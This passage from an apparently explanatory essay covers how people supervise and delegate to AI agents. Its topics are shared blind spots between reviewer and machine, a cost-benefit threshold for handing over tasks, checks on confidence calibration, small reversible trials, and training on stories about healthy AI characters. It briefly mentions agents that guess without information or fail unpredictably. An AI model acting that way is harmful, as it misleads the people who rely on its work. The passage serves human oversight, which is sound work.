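The more serious difficulty is that the supervisor may share the machine's blind spots. With confirmation bias, for example, a reviewer who favours the same conclusion as the machine is unlikely to question its evidence. Suppose a machine makes a mistake in 10% of jobs. If the supervisor overlooks a tenth of those mistakes, 1% of jobs go wrong unnoticed. If she shares the machine's blind spots and overlooks 60% of them, the figure is 6%. A machine that made mistakes in 20% of jobs, but different ones from hers, would leave only 2% unnoticed if she still overlooked a tenth of them. The less accurate machine could do worse, however, if she doesn't think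 to look for strange mistakes. Which effect is larger has to be measured for each kind of work.

The case for copying some human qualities is stronger than the case for copying human limits. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's character, uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts. It adds that certain human-like qualities "may be actively desirable". Kutasov and colleagues applied this idea by training models on about 12,000 stories about AI characters with good mental health, who set sensible boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. They hoped the model would then behave in new situations as a psychologically healthy person might. Adding the stories cut bad behaviour in the dilemmas by a factor of 1.3 to 3, though the team says that any stories about kind and ethical AI might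 have had the same effect.

A machine can have this kind of character without forgetting things or losing concentration, so a supervisor can reasonably want one that shares her idea of honesty and has a better memory than she does.

### Before handing over a new task

How much evidence someone needs depends mainly on what a failure would cost. If success is worth *B* and failure costs *L*, handing over the task is worthwhile when the chance of success is greater than

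*L* / (*B* + *L*)

Suppose a success brings a gain of 10. If someone can undo a failure, so that the loss is only 2, a 17% chance of success is enough to justify attempting the task. If a failure would mean a loss of 990, the chance has to be above 99%, and establishing that takes about 300 trials without a failure. Making a task reversible, by working on a copy or keeping a backup, can greatly reduce the testing needed, provided that somebody notices a failure in time.

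The owner can also ask the system how confident it is and which parts of the task are new to it. Its answer is useful only if its confidence was higher on past tasks that went well than on those that went badly, which she can check from its record. Rabanser and colleagues asked their agents for a confidence rating after each task was finished. The owner needs a rating before the work starts, when it may be less accurate. A system that often guesses when it lacks the relevant information needs closer checking, however good it is at learning.

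A small trial can then reveal serious problems with little effort. An office manager could give an agent copies of ten old reports before letting it into the archive. She should repeat the trial with different wording, since one success may be luck. Even five clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 45%, which is plenty of assurance when the work is easy to undo but far too little otherwise. The trial should also include a case where the right response is to stop and ask, because a trial that goes smoothly can't show what the agent does when given a task it can't handle.

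Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to real work, with higher minimums for agents that act without human review. An agent that fails unpredictably at a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but a bad choice for running a process alone.

The householder can divide the work on the burst pipe in the same way. She can let the robot turn off the water without asking, because anyone can turn it on again, but require it to phone her before it uses a wrench on the pipe.
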